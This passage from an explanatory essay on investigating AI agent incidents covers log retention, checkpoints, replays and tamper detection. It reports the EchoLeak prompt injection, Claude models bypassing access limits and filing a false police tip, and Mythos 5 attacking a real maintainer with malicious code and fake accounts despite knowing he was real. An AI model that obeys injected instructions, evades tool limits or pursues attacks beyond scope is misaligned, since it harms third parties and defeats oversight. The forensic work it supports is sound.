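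Published policies only partly show what else a provider records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Many of the frameworks mention logs of prompts and model calls, and about half describe a dedicated process for investigating incidents, but the level of detail varies widely. The comparison covers what developers say they monitor, but not how long they keep the results. Internal practice may be better than the public documents suggest, but a customer can't use those documents to work out whether a particular log will still exist on day 40.

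### What Ezell and colleagues would keep

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work out which records would test them. Some causes lie in the system, such as its training, system prompt or agent software. Others lie in the context, which includes the task, tools and available information. The most immediate causes are cognitive errors, their term for visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They use the term to sort failures, without assuming that a model thinks as people do.

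To test these explanations, they want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, including filters and the code that interprets the model's output. Each entry should have a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and an identifier for the model or component. Developers should also log the changes in each new model version, covering training data, methods and the surrounding software.

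For tools, they ask for a record of what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, what errors occurred and how the agent gained access. They also want the state of the tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Activity logs don't always capture this. For example, a log of screenshots from a browser agent may not show that the user had accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

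Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could establish that Copilot's software had neither filtered out the malicious instructions nor blocked the harmful output, but not why the model followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's requests, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

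The remedy depends on which explanation is right, and the public advisories don't contain the evidence needed to decide. Ezell and colleagues list the evidence that would help: the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning, and the history of changes to Copilot's defences, including the fix. Only the reasoning bears directly on which explanation is right, and it is the record a customer is most likely to have only in summary. The other records would still make it easier to judge between the explanations. For instance, if the intermediate prompt presented the email's text the same way as the user's own words, the first explanation would become more likely.

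Complete logs are expensive to store and full of personal information. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs, while the developer keeps the full ones for an initial period and extends it if an investigation becomes necessary. The initial period would be longer for agents in riskier settings, such as those that help with financial decisions or can make purchases, so it would be longer for the payment assistant.

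### When nobody notices in time

Extending the period saves a log only if someone notices the failure before the initial period runs out. Let $P$ be the time between the first relevant event and the failure, $D$ the delay before anyone notices the failure, and $R$ the time it takes to stop the deletion. The retention limit $L$ has to satisfy

$$L > P + D + R$$

In the payment example, an administrator loosened the permission nine days before the wrong payment. If log entries are deleted after 30 days and stopping the deletion takes one day, the log will cover the whole sequence only if someone notices the payment within 20 days.

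Real delays can be much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Link shortening also creates a problem for logs, because a request log may contain only the short link, and only the shortening service then has a record of the destination.

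On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about a case. Its task involved inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notification to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the incident.

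The police had a record of the tip all along but no reason to look for it. Many systems also delete spam early. If the website that received the form had emptied its spam after 30 days, it would have had no record to independently confirm Anthropic's account.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed some relevant transcripts. In August, staff came across the missing set while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and scanning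 it revealed a fourth case, from January.

At least six months had passed by then. The table compares both delays with various limits. None of these limits applied to Anthropic's test transcripts, but a company with a similar failure could face any of them.

| Record | Limit | After 81 days | After six to eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's runtime log | 24 hours, applied at the next start | Gone, if anyone restarted the program | Gone, if anyone restarted the program |
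| OpenClaw's register of subagents | 60 minutes by default | Gone | Gone |
| Deleted OpenClaw session | None; renamed only | Present, unless someone removed the file | Present, unless someone removed the file |
| Provider's copy, Anthropic's 2025 default | 30 days | Gone | Gone |
| Provider's copy after a detected policy violation, 2025 | Up to two years | Possibly present | Possibly present |
| Log kept for the EU's legal minimum | Six months | Present | Gone |

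The two-year limit applies only if the provider has detected a violation; otherwise, the ordinary 30-day limit applies. Automated monitoring alone can't catch every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Those incidents were failures of a running service, which customers have good reason to report. Quiet failures by agents, such as a false tip that lands in a spam folder, probably take longer to detect because nobody has a reason to complain.

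After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Such a search depends on the transcripts being complete as well as preserved. If the software had cut off long tool results before saving them, a web address near the end of one could have been lost, and the first pass might have missed that transcript.

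## Checkpoints, model versions and attempts to replay the failure

A complete transcript shows what a model did once. Investigators need the model itself, running under the same conditions, to find out whether it would do the same thing again or what caused the behavior.

### How checkpoints and models disappear

Training a large model can take weeks, and the training software saves checkpoints along the way so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. Each one is big. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 GB, and the software needs further data to resume training. Engineers therefore often set it to keep only the latest few. If the software saves a checkpoint every $s$ steps and keeps $k$ of them, it deletes the checkpoint from step $t$ when it saves the one from step

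$$t + ks$$

If the software saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and keeps only the latest three, it deletes the checkpoint from step 5,000 when it saves the one from step 8,000. If 1,000 steps take two hours, the deleted checkpoint existed for six hours.

The released checkpoint usually survives, because the company needs it to run the service. Earlier checkpoints matter when investigators suspect that something in training, such as poisoned data, caused the fault. Suppose a run lasted 50,000 steps and the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and kept all 50. Investigators could test one from the middle, rule out half the run, and repeat. They would find the first faulty checkpoint in about six tests, if the fault persisted once it appeared. If only the last three checkpoints survive and the fault arose at step 12,000, all three will have it, and investigators will learn only that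 it arose before step 48,000.

Providers also retire finished models. Requests to the old name then fail or go to a successor, although the company may still have the weights. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* of November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This guards against permanent loss, but a customer or regulator who wants to test a retired model still needs Anthropic to run it. Anyone who downloaded the weights of an open-weight model can keep them and check them against a published hash. For other retired models, outsiders have only the outputs that somebody saved.

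### How an intact trace can lose its meaning

Saved outputs have their own weakness, which Spichiger and Adelstein describe as a general problem for digital evidence. They start from the premise that data can't be interpreted on its own. Their conference slides show the number 1743683730, which could be a time on 3 April 2025 or the internet address 103.238.128.146. An examiner chooses between such readings using reference data, usually obtained by running the same program on a test device and seeing what it writes.

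Reference data has to come from a version of the system that behaves like the one that left the trace. For instance, a Windows registry setting can lose its effect when Microsoft adds a newer one that overrides it. An examiner who tested the wrong version would misread the old setting.

This used to be manageable, because a seized laptop still has the same file system after a year in storage, and examiners can generally find old hardware and software. But nobody can store a remote server in the same way. Its operator may change the code every day, publish no history of the changes, and test different versions on different users at the same time. It can take months or years for an examiner to get to the case, and by then the version that left the trace may no longer exist anywhere the examiner can reach.

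A hash only shows that the saved data is unchanged, so it can't reveal the problem. Spichiger and Adelstein imagine a game that stores a list of user IDs on a phone. The list could contain people the owner had played with or people who were available to play, and the operator could switch from one to the other without altering anything on the phone. An examiner who tested the game a year later would learn what the list meant at the time of the test, which is not necessarily what it meant when the data was saved.

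If these premises hold, a trace can be perfectly preserved and still lose its value as evidence. Spichiger and Adelstein graph this with damage to the trace on one axis and change in the reference system on the other. An intact trace whose reference system has changed beyond recognition can be worth as little as a badly damaged trace with an excellent reference. They therefore want the definition of preservation to include collecting reference data, just as shoe-mark examiners have to secure a suspect's shoe before further wear alters the sole.

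The graph is conceptual and has no units, and the paper doesn't measure how fast reference data decays, but its examples show that timing matters. In one case it describes, a phone's clock drifted a long way while the phone was in an evidence store. Because someone had checked the clock when the phone was seized, the examiner could show that the drift came later and hadn't affected the traces. In a Massachusetts case about events in 2015, the prosecution's expert tested the reliability of an iPhone's location records only while preparing for trial. The court excluded the records, partly because of insufficient testing. The slides conclude only that findings reached by proper methods remain valid, but that some will become harder to reach.

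The argument applies very well to hosted models. In the payment example, the provider replaced the model on 17 March without changing its name, and the company began its full investigation on 9 May. Suppose the transcript shows that the assistant paid without first using a tool to check the account number. The company can no longer measure how often the old model skipped this check, so it can't tell whether the failure was a rare lapse or a habit. If the model available in May checks every time, an investigator might even suspect that someone had tampered with the assistant in March.

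The company could have avoided this by submitting the same context a hundred times on 11 March, with the payment tool disconnected, and saving the results. Spichiger and Adelstein suggest prioritizing systems that change quickly and have little documentation, as is the case for most hosted models.

### Signed weights and tests for a changed model

A provider could remove much of the doubt by proving which model it ran. It can compute a hash of the weights and sign it with a secret key, so that others can check who signed the hash and whether it has been altered. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing weights and datasets where investigators have full access. They list version attestation as an open problem for outsiders, who have to rely on the version name the provider reports.

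A signature on a weights file doesn't prove that the file produced a particular reply. To show that, the provider would have to sign a record for each response, and the customer would still have to trust the software or hardware that identified the model. The weights are also only part of the service. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking hosted models, treats what it tests as a combination of model family, version, numerical precision, serving and token-selection settings, and API behaviour. A provider could change the settings and the API behaviour without changing the signed file.

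When there is no attestation, outsiders can test whether the service still behaves as it did. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test for services that return the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so checking whether they are equal would constantly raise false alarms. The test uses statistics to distinguish a real change from this noise, and it can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning (additional training on new examples).

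Averaging makes such sensitivity possible. Suppose individual measurements scatter with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an update moves their average by 0.01. Two single measurements couldn't reveal the update. With $n$ measurements before and $n$ after, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

For $n = 100$ this is about 0.003, so the shift is more than three times the standard error and would rarely arise by chance.

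*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model has changed or that it hasn't. A good test keeps both false alarms and missed changes low while using few paid requests. A test that runs every hour and wrongly reports a change 1 per cent of the time will raise about seven false alarms in 30 days, so an investigator should repeat the test before using an alarm to date a model change.

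Other tests compare the service with a trusted copy, which restricts them to open-weight models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers, among other cases, a provider that secretly replaces Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. For a fixed number of requests, the rank-based test detected substitutions more often than two rival methods. It also used ordinary-looking requests, because a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. A provider might also send only some requests to the compressed version. If it sends one in ten, there is a 12 per cent chance that 20 test requests will all miss the compressed version ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$).

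These tests can show that the service has changed, but *Ventor-QTest* points out that text alone can't show which component changed or whether the provider changed it on purpose. A new system prompt could trigger the same alarm as new weights. The tests also need a baseline from before the change, so the payment company can't learn anything about March from a series begun in May. If it had tested the service every day since February, a lasting shift in the results between 16 and 17 March would have shown when that part of the incident state ended, even without the provider's help.

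### Why a replay can differ from the original

Even if the provider can still run the March model, submitting the recorded context again may produce a different result. The most familiar cause is sampling. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks among them at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

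In practice, running a model again on the same input often doesn't produce the same output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

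The order of additions varies because servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The same request may therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at a busy moment than at a quiet one. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one ranks first, and all the later text builds on that choice.

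Thinking Machines found that parallel processing on the chips doesn't cause the differences between repeated runs of language models in normal use. Many engineers had blamed it because thousands of calculations run at once and may finish in an unpredictable order. But when a GPU repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result was identical. The server is predictable given all the requests in the batch, but each customer knows only their own request.

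The company tested this in 2025 by sending the same prompt 1,000 times to a 235-billion-weight Qwen model at temperature zero. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that the model returned 80 different responses, which matched for the first 102 tokens. According to *The Unseen Variable*, all 1,000 responses were identical once the team replaced the standard calculation routines with ones that give the same result for any batch size. A replay that departs from the transcript after about 100 tokens is therefore poor evidence that someone altered the transcript or changed the model.

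Repeatable arithmetic takes longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent for SGLang, an open-source serving program, compared with 61.5 per cent in Thinking Machines' own version. A provider might not accept this slowdown for all its traffic but could switch on repeatable arithmetic for an investigation. The replays would then match one another, but they still might not match the original, which ran with ordinary arithmetic in a batch that nobody recorded.

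Differences in context usually affect a replay more than rounding does. If the assistant has since corrected the account number in its memory file, a replay in May that loads the current file would pay the right account, and the investigator might conclude that the failure was a fluke. Investigators need to supply the memory, retrieved passages and system prompt as they were at the time of the failure.

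Outside services change as well. A web page may have new text, or a supplier may have closed an account. Investigators can give the model the recorded tool results instead of contacting the live services, which also prevents a second wrong payment. This works only while the replay makes the same requests as the original run. If the model requests a page that the original run never opened, there is no recorded result, and the investigator has to stop, use the live page or invent a reply.

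Gruber and Hilgert found the same variation in OpenClaw, where one request for a reminder left different traces on different runs. For example, an agent could schedule a job in one run and write a note in another. Repeating the request many times would show how common each trace is.

### What a clean replay proves

A replay that doesn't reproduce the failure is easy to overrate. If the failure occurs with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

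$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

After a hundred runs without a failure, an assistant that makes 20,000 similar payments a month could still be sending 600 of them to the wrong account. An investigator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure at least once.

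The calculation also assumes that the replays used the same model and context as the original run. If the provider has changed the model, 10,000 replays without a failure put a tight limit only on the new model's failure rate.

If the failure recurs even once in a replay, the recorded context is enough to produce it in that model, without an intruder or a hardware fault. To find out which part of the context was responsible, investigators have to vary one part at a time and see whether the failure rate changes. A British government body did this on a large scale in 2026.

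### The AI Security Institute's replay of its July incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of AI models. In one challenge, a model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and nine of those 10.

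In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

The model's reasoning had described its human targets as "personas" in the exercise, so one possible explanation for the attack was that the model had mistaken real people for simulated ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with replays. They could do so because they still had the transcript and could still run Mythos 5.

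They started the replay from a summary of the session up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, rather than from the beginning. They produced the summary with the same compaction process as the original test, and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access answered all the tool calls, drawing on information in the original transcripts, so the model could still receive a plausible reply if it took a new path.

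The team then wrote 16 edits to the summary, each of which made it clearer that the maintainer was a real person or had nothing to do with the exercise. One added that the account existed long before the exercise, and another that the attack would have consequences for real people. For each of ten models, the team ran 25 replays at every even number of edits from 0 to 16, making 225 replays per model. In separate runs, they gave the models the same summaries and asked them directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

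With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 edits in place, which puts the true rate of continuing at 89 per cent or higher, at 95 per cent confidence. Correcting the information didn't stop the attack, so a mistake about who was real can't be the whole explanation.

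An explicit order had far more effect. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays (12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 31 per cent). Järviniemi and colleagues find even this rate concerning, though they note that such orders normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message. The edited summary also still listed further steps of the attack among its plans, which contradicted the order.

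None of the replays used the exact original context. The agent software's summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which misdescribed real people and services as simulated. The team replaced them with neutral terms in every version, including the one with no numbered edits. The attack continued without those labels, so they weren't necessary to keep it going. The replays can't show whether similar labels had helped to start it.

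The replays also all began from one run in which the attack was well under way, so they measured how often a model would continue an attack. Models might start one much less often. Only 9 of the 43 original Mythos 5 runs included any unsanctioned action. The other models started from an attack that Mythos 5 had prepared, and GPT-5.5, for example, frequently continued it.

A broader experiment came closer to measuring how often models start such attacks. The team generated 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and ran every model several times on each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. The difference between GPT-5.5's results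 here and in the replays supports the distinction between starting an attack and continuing one, although the replay figures also count preparations for an attack, while this experiment counted only attempts at delivery.

The models' answers depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that the attack would harm real people. When the team asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

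Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for answering that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its responses to that question, it cited the project's CLAUDE.md file, but many human programmers keep such a file for their coding assistant. In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, even though the year was 2026. It answered that the maintainer was simulated more often as the simulated attack went on. An automated review of the tool results found evidence that the maintainer was simulated in only 1 of 25 runs, and evidence against it in 18.

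Järviniemi and colleagues infer "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tended to reason towards whatever conclusion let it complete the task. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company, and all the errors were in the same direction. This is reasonable evidence of a bias, but investigators can't directly observe its cause by replaying the failure.

The replays also helped explain an odd trace in the original record. The summarised reasoning from the July run contained a refusal to continue, although the attack went ahead. Similar refusals appeared in 15 to 45 per cent of the replays with summarised reasoning, depending on the model. The team thinks the separate model that writes the summaries produced them. Without the replays for comparison, an investigator could have read the July refusal as a sign that the model had recognised the attack as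 wrong. The team could collect this reference data only because the same summarising system was still available.

Replays in which the failure didn't recur were harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 didn't continue the attack in any of its 225 replays, which puts the upper limit on its rate at about 1.3 per cent if they all count as the same test. But its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The limit may therefore apply only to situations that look like a test. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results for a similar reason. In 89 per cent of its runs in the broader experiment, its reasoning stated that the tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned even the possibility of fabrication in only 9 per cent of its replays, so the simulation probably had less effect on the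 main finding.

AISI had better access than most investigators will get. It could read the full reasoning of every model it analysed, and it shared findings with Anthropic throughout, but it lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. The team suspects that training rewarded reasoning that led to completed tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound, but describes its evidence as relatively indirect. Anthropic could test this by running the same replays on earlier checkpoints of the model, if it kept them.

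## Disturbed scenes and missing traces

Scavengers, water, roots and people disturb human remains, and each tends to leave a recognisable pattern. Dogs and other carnivores chew the soft ends off long bones, and rodents cut rows of parallel grooves. A current usually carries ribs and vertebrae away before the skull, and it rounds the edges of bones it rolls along the bed. Roots etch shallow, branching lines. A spade that hits an old bone exposes a surface paler than the stained bone around it.

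SWGANTH lists all these agents but asks examiners to describe a mark before they interpret it. For example, they would record a suspected gold coating as yellow-coloured metal. An investigator of an AI failure can likewise record that a log has no entries between 14:01 and 14:03 before considering whether someone deleted any.

### Signs left by each actor

Changes to digital traces have patterns too, because each actor has different means and reasons for making them.

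| Actor | What it changes | Sign to look for | Possible lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent during its task | Files, memory, outside accounts | A tool call and its result in the transcript | A person using the same account |
| Automatic clean-up | Old logs, finished tasks, temporary files | Losses that follow age or size, whatever the content | Someone deleting whole files by hand |
| Responder | Processes, software version, settings | Start-up entries, a new version number, a new configuration backup | An automatic restart or update |
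| Attacker | Logs, memory, dates, instructions | Losses that follow content, and records that disagree | A crash or normal file-system behaviour |
| Investigator | Sessions, memory, devices that someone switches on | Activity after the incident | Ordinary continued use |

An agent's own changes are usually the easiest to identify. When OpenClaw's agent runs a shell command, the transcript may record how long the command took and whether it succeeded. But an agent can write a script and schedule it with the operating system. If the script changes files the next day, those changes will have no matching tool call, so the investigator has to find the earlier call that created the script.

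Automatic clean-up follows rules, so an investigator can check whether those rules would have produced a gap in the logs. OpenClaw typically writes one log file a day, and its clean-up applies a 24-hour limit by deleting whole files. That rule can't explain why Tuesday's file is missing if Monday's and Wednesday's survive, or why a busy hour is missing from the middle of a surviving file.

Responders' repairs can destroy as much evidence as an attacker, though seldom on purpose. A restart can trigger the log clean-up, and a patch replaces the code needed to explain an odd trace. A rollback may restore a configuration identical to an old backup, which investigators can detect by comparing hashes. The simplest remedy is for responders to write down each command and the time they ran it.

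An attacker with enough access can imitate any of the other causes of missing traces, for example by deleting every log from one week so that the loss looks routine. An attacker can also act through the agent. Gruber and Hilgert warn of an assistant that completes a harmless task while secretly sending data elsewhere, and of online content designed to interfere with visiting agents. The transcript would then correctly show that the agent made the tool call, and the attacker's trace would be in the text the agent had read earlier. Gruber and Hilgert recommend tracing each significant action back to its origin, which may be a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the model's own earlier reasoning.

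### Tool calls missing from the transcript

OpenClaw's runtime log and transcripts share identifiers for tool calls, so an investigator can check one against the other. For example, the log for 10 March might contain 41 identifiers and the transcripts only 40 of them. Gruber and Hilgert treat such a mismatch as a possible sign that someone has tampered with the transcript.

When a call appears in the log but not in the session's transcript, there are innocent explanations to rule out first. The call may be in the transcript of a subagent or a scheduled job, or in a deleted session's transcript, which OpenClaw renames and keeps. The program may also have crashed after writing to the log but before writing to the transcript.

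The transcript's structure may also reveal tampering. Each entry records its parent's identifier, so deleting an entry leaves the next one pointing to an identifier that no longer exists. Model messages also record why the model stopped. A message that stopped to use a tool but contains no tool call would be suspicious, as would a token count much higher than the surviving text can account for. Gruber and Hilgert describe these fields but don't test them as ways to detect tampering, and a careful forger could alter them too.

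A call that appears in the transcript but not in the log is much weaker evidence, because the log may have been kept for only a day. Agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both files are on the same machine and an intruder who can edit one can probably edit the other. An outside record, such as the bank's, is a better check.

### Questioning the model

Asking an assistant in the original session why it did something changes the evidence. The software adds the question and the answer to the transcript, and in a long session the extra text can trigger compaction. The assistant may also write about the exchange in its daily notes, so an answer given on 11 March could affect what it does on 12 March.

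A badly worded question can create false evidence. Suppose an operator asks the payment assistant why it ignored the warning about changed bank details, when no such warning was ever in its context. The model may apologise and write in its notes that it ignored the warning. Someone who reads those notes in May could take them as evidence that the model saw a warning and ignored it.

Even a neutral question about why the model acted doesn't retrieve a memory of the decision. The weights didn't change during the failure, and the intermediate values from the original calculation are usually gone. The model receives the transcript with the new question at the end, and its account of its motives is new text generated in response. If the transcript includes the original reasoning, the model can use it, as can anyone else who reads the transcript.

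Gruber and Hilgert cite tests which found that even the reasoning a model writes before it answers often omits what shaped the answer. An explanation written after the event probably deserves even less trust, because by then the model's context also includes the outcome and perhaps an angry message about it.

In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Claude Mythos 5's answers about the attack also did not reliably predict whether the model would continue it. Neither those replays nor the earlier tests show how often a model's explanation of a past failure is wrong, so an investigator can't say how much to discount such an explanation.

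Asking the model for an explanation can still be useful, because it can go through a very long transcript in seconds and may point out a passage that the investigator has missed. If the payment assistant answers that it took the account number from an attached invoice, the investigator can open the invoice and check. If the number is there, replays with and without the invoice can test whether the invoice caused the payment. The investigator then uses the explanation as a lead and bases the conclusion on the invoice and the replays.

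The investigator should put the questions to a copy. They can duplicate the transcript, memory and working files on a separate machine, disconnect the tools, and start each question from a fresh duplicate so that one answer doesn't influence the next. Matching hashes of the original files, taken before and after the questioning, would show that the files didn't change. If the model is hosted, the questions still reach the provider and may add to its logs, so the investigator should note when they were sent.

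A useful control is to give the same transcript and question to a different model. If both models give the same explanation, the first model's answer probably reflects what any reader would infer from the text, and it is not evidence that the model has special knowledge of its own decision.

### Dating data by its position on a disk

When someone may have falsified a file's date, the file's position on the disk can provide independent evidence. Casey calls this analysis digital stratigraphy. Some file systems, notably the FAT systems common on memory cards, tend to put each new file in the next free space after the last one. Until something is deleted, later files therefore have higher positions, much as later layers of soil lie above earlier ones. Casey plotted position against creation time for files on cards from cameras and phones. The points climbed steadily and dropped suddenly where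 the owner had deleted pictures and the device had reused the space.

Such plots can reveal a deletion even when the names, dates and contents of the deleted files cannot be recovered. In one case, someone had copied a large set of files to a disk, so their positions should have risen in an unbroken line. The line had large gaps, which Casey considers strong evidence of mass deletion. In another case, the owner of a computer had run a defragmentation program, which rearranges files into orderly groups. The way one disputed document was stored showed that it had reached the disk after the program ran, although its creation date was earlier.

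Casey also warns that analysts have mistaken normal file-system behaviour for concealment, as with the zeroes on the floppy disk that looked like wiping. Another example is file tunnelling, a Windows feature that gives a new file the creation date of a just-deleted file with the same name. In a contract dispute, this made a Word document look backdated. Casey reproduced the effect with a document created in February 2015 and saved again under the same name in June 2017. The creation date on the disk was still 2015, but the date inside the document had changed to 2017.

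Sometimes an analyst can't tell tampering from an innocent cause. In a dispute over who owned a company, floppy disks held deleted faxes about a transfer of shares. The faxes occupied space that the disks' records assigned to files created after the dates printed on the faxes. Someone might have written backdated faxes over the newer files, or Windows might have reserved the space for those files and never filled it, leaving genuine old faxes in place. The disks' file system, FAT, doesn't record which happened, and the judges found the analysis inconclusive.

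The method is harder to apply to the machines that run AI agents. NTFS, the usual file system on Windows, fits files into suitable gaps, so a file's position on a busy disk is weak evidence of when it was written. Casey lists ext4, which is common on Linux, among the systems that still need study. But within some of an agent's files, the order of the entries shows the order in which they were written. OpenClaw adds each new log entry at the end of the file, so an entry dated 14:02 should not come between entries dated 15:10 and 15:12. If one does, someone may have inserted it later, or the computer's clock may have been corrected.

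### What a missing record proves

Investigators also have to decide what to conclude when they find nothing. Suppose the evidence so far makes it equally likely that an agent did or didn't make a particular tool call. If it made the call, the software would have logged it with probability $q$, and the log entry would have survived with probability $s$. The chance of finding no record of a real call is then $1 - qs$. If there was no call, the chance of finding no record is 1. With even prior odds, Bayes' theorem gives

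$$P(\text{call} \mid \text{no record}) = \frac{1 - qs}{(1 - qs) + 1}$$

Let $q$ be 0.95. If every log survives, $s$ is 1, and finding no record lowers the probability of the call from 50 per cent to 0.05/1.05, or about 5 per cent. If only one log in five survives, $s$ is 0.2 and $qs$ is 0.19, so the probability falls only to 0.81/1.81, or about 45 per cent.

The 45 per cent figure applies when the investigator can't tell whether the relevant log survived. If the investigator knows that the log for that session survived and it doesn't contain the call, the probability is 5 per cent again. If the investigator knows that the log is missing and its loss had nothing to do with the call, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

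A trusted outside record can supply the numbers. If the bank lists 50 payments by the assistant in March and the surviving logs contain 10 of them, $qs$ is about 0.2 for payments. A test system can show how often the software logs a call. A value as high as 0.95 is plausible only for traces that ordinary code writes every time. Gruber and Hilgert found that configuration files and patterns of file creation were the same across their runs, but the model's reasoning, choice of tools and memory notes varied. A missing memory note is therefore weak evidence that an event didn't happen.

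The formula also assumes that logs are equally likely to survive whether or not the call took place, which would be false if someone deleted logs to hide a call. Suppose routine clean-up removes 80 per cent of logs, and after an improper call someone deletes half of the remaining logs. A log is then missing in 90 per cent of cases with a call and 80 per cent of cases without one, so a missing log raises the probability of a call only from 50 to 53 per cent. If routine clean-up removes just 1 per cent of logs, the same missing log raises it to 98 per cent. A missing log is suspicious only to the extent that routine losses are rare, so investigators need to know how the clean-up works before they accuse anyone.

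### The missing Autopilot data in Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 led to a long dispute over missing data. George McGee was driving his Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while he bent to look for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

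The missing item was a "snapshot", a package of data that the car's computer assembles after a crash and sends to Tesla. Tesla can use it to make a video showing what the car's systems detected. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found videos from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs. It said it had searched for the snapshot using the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

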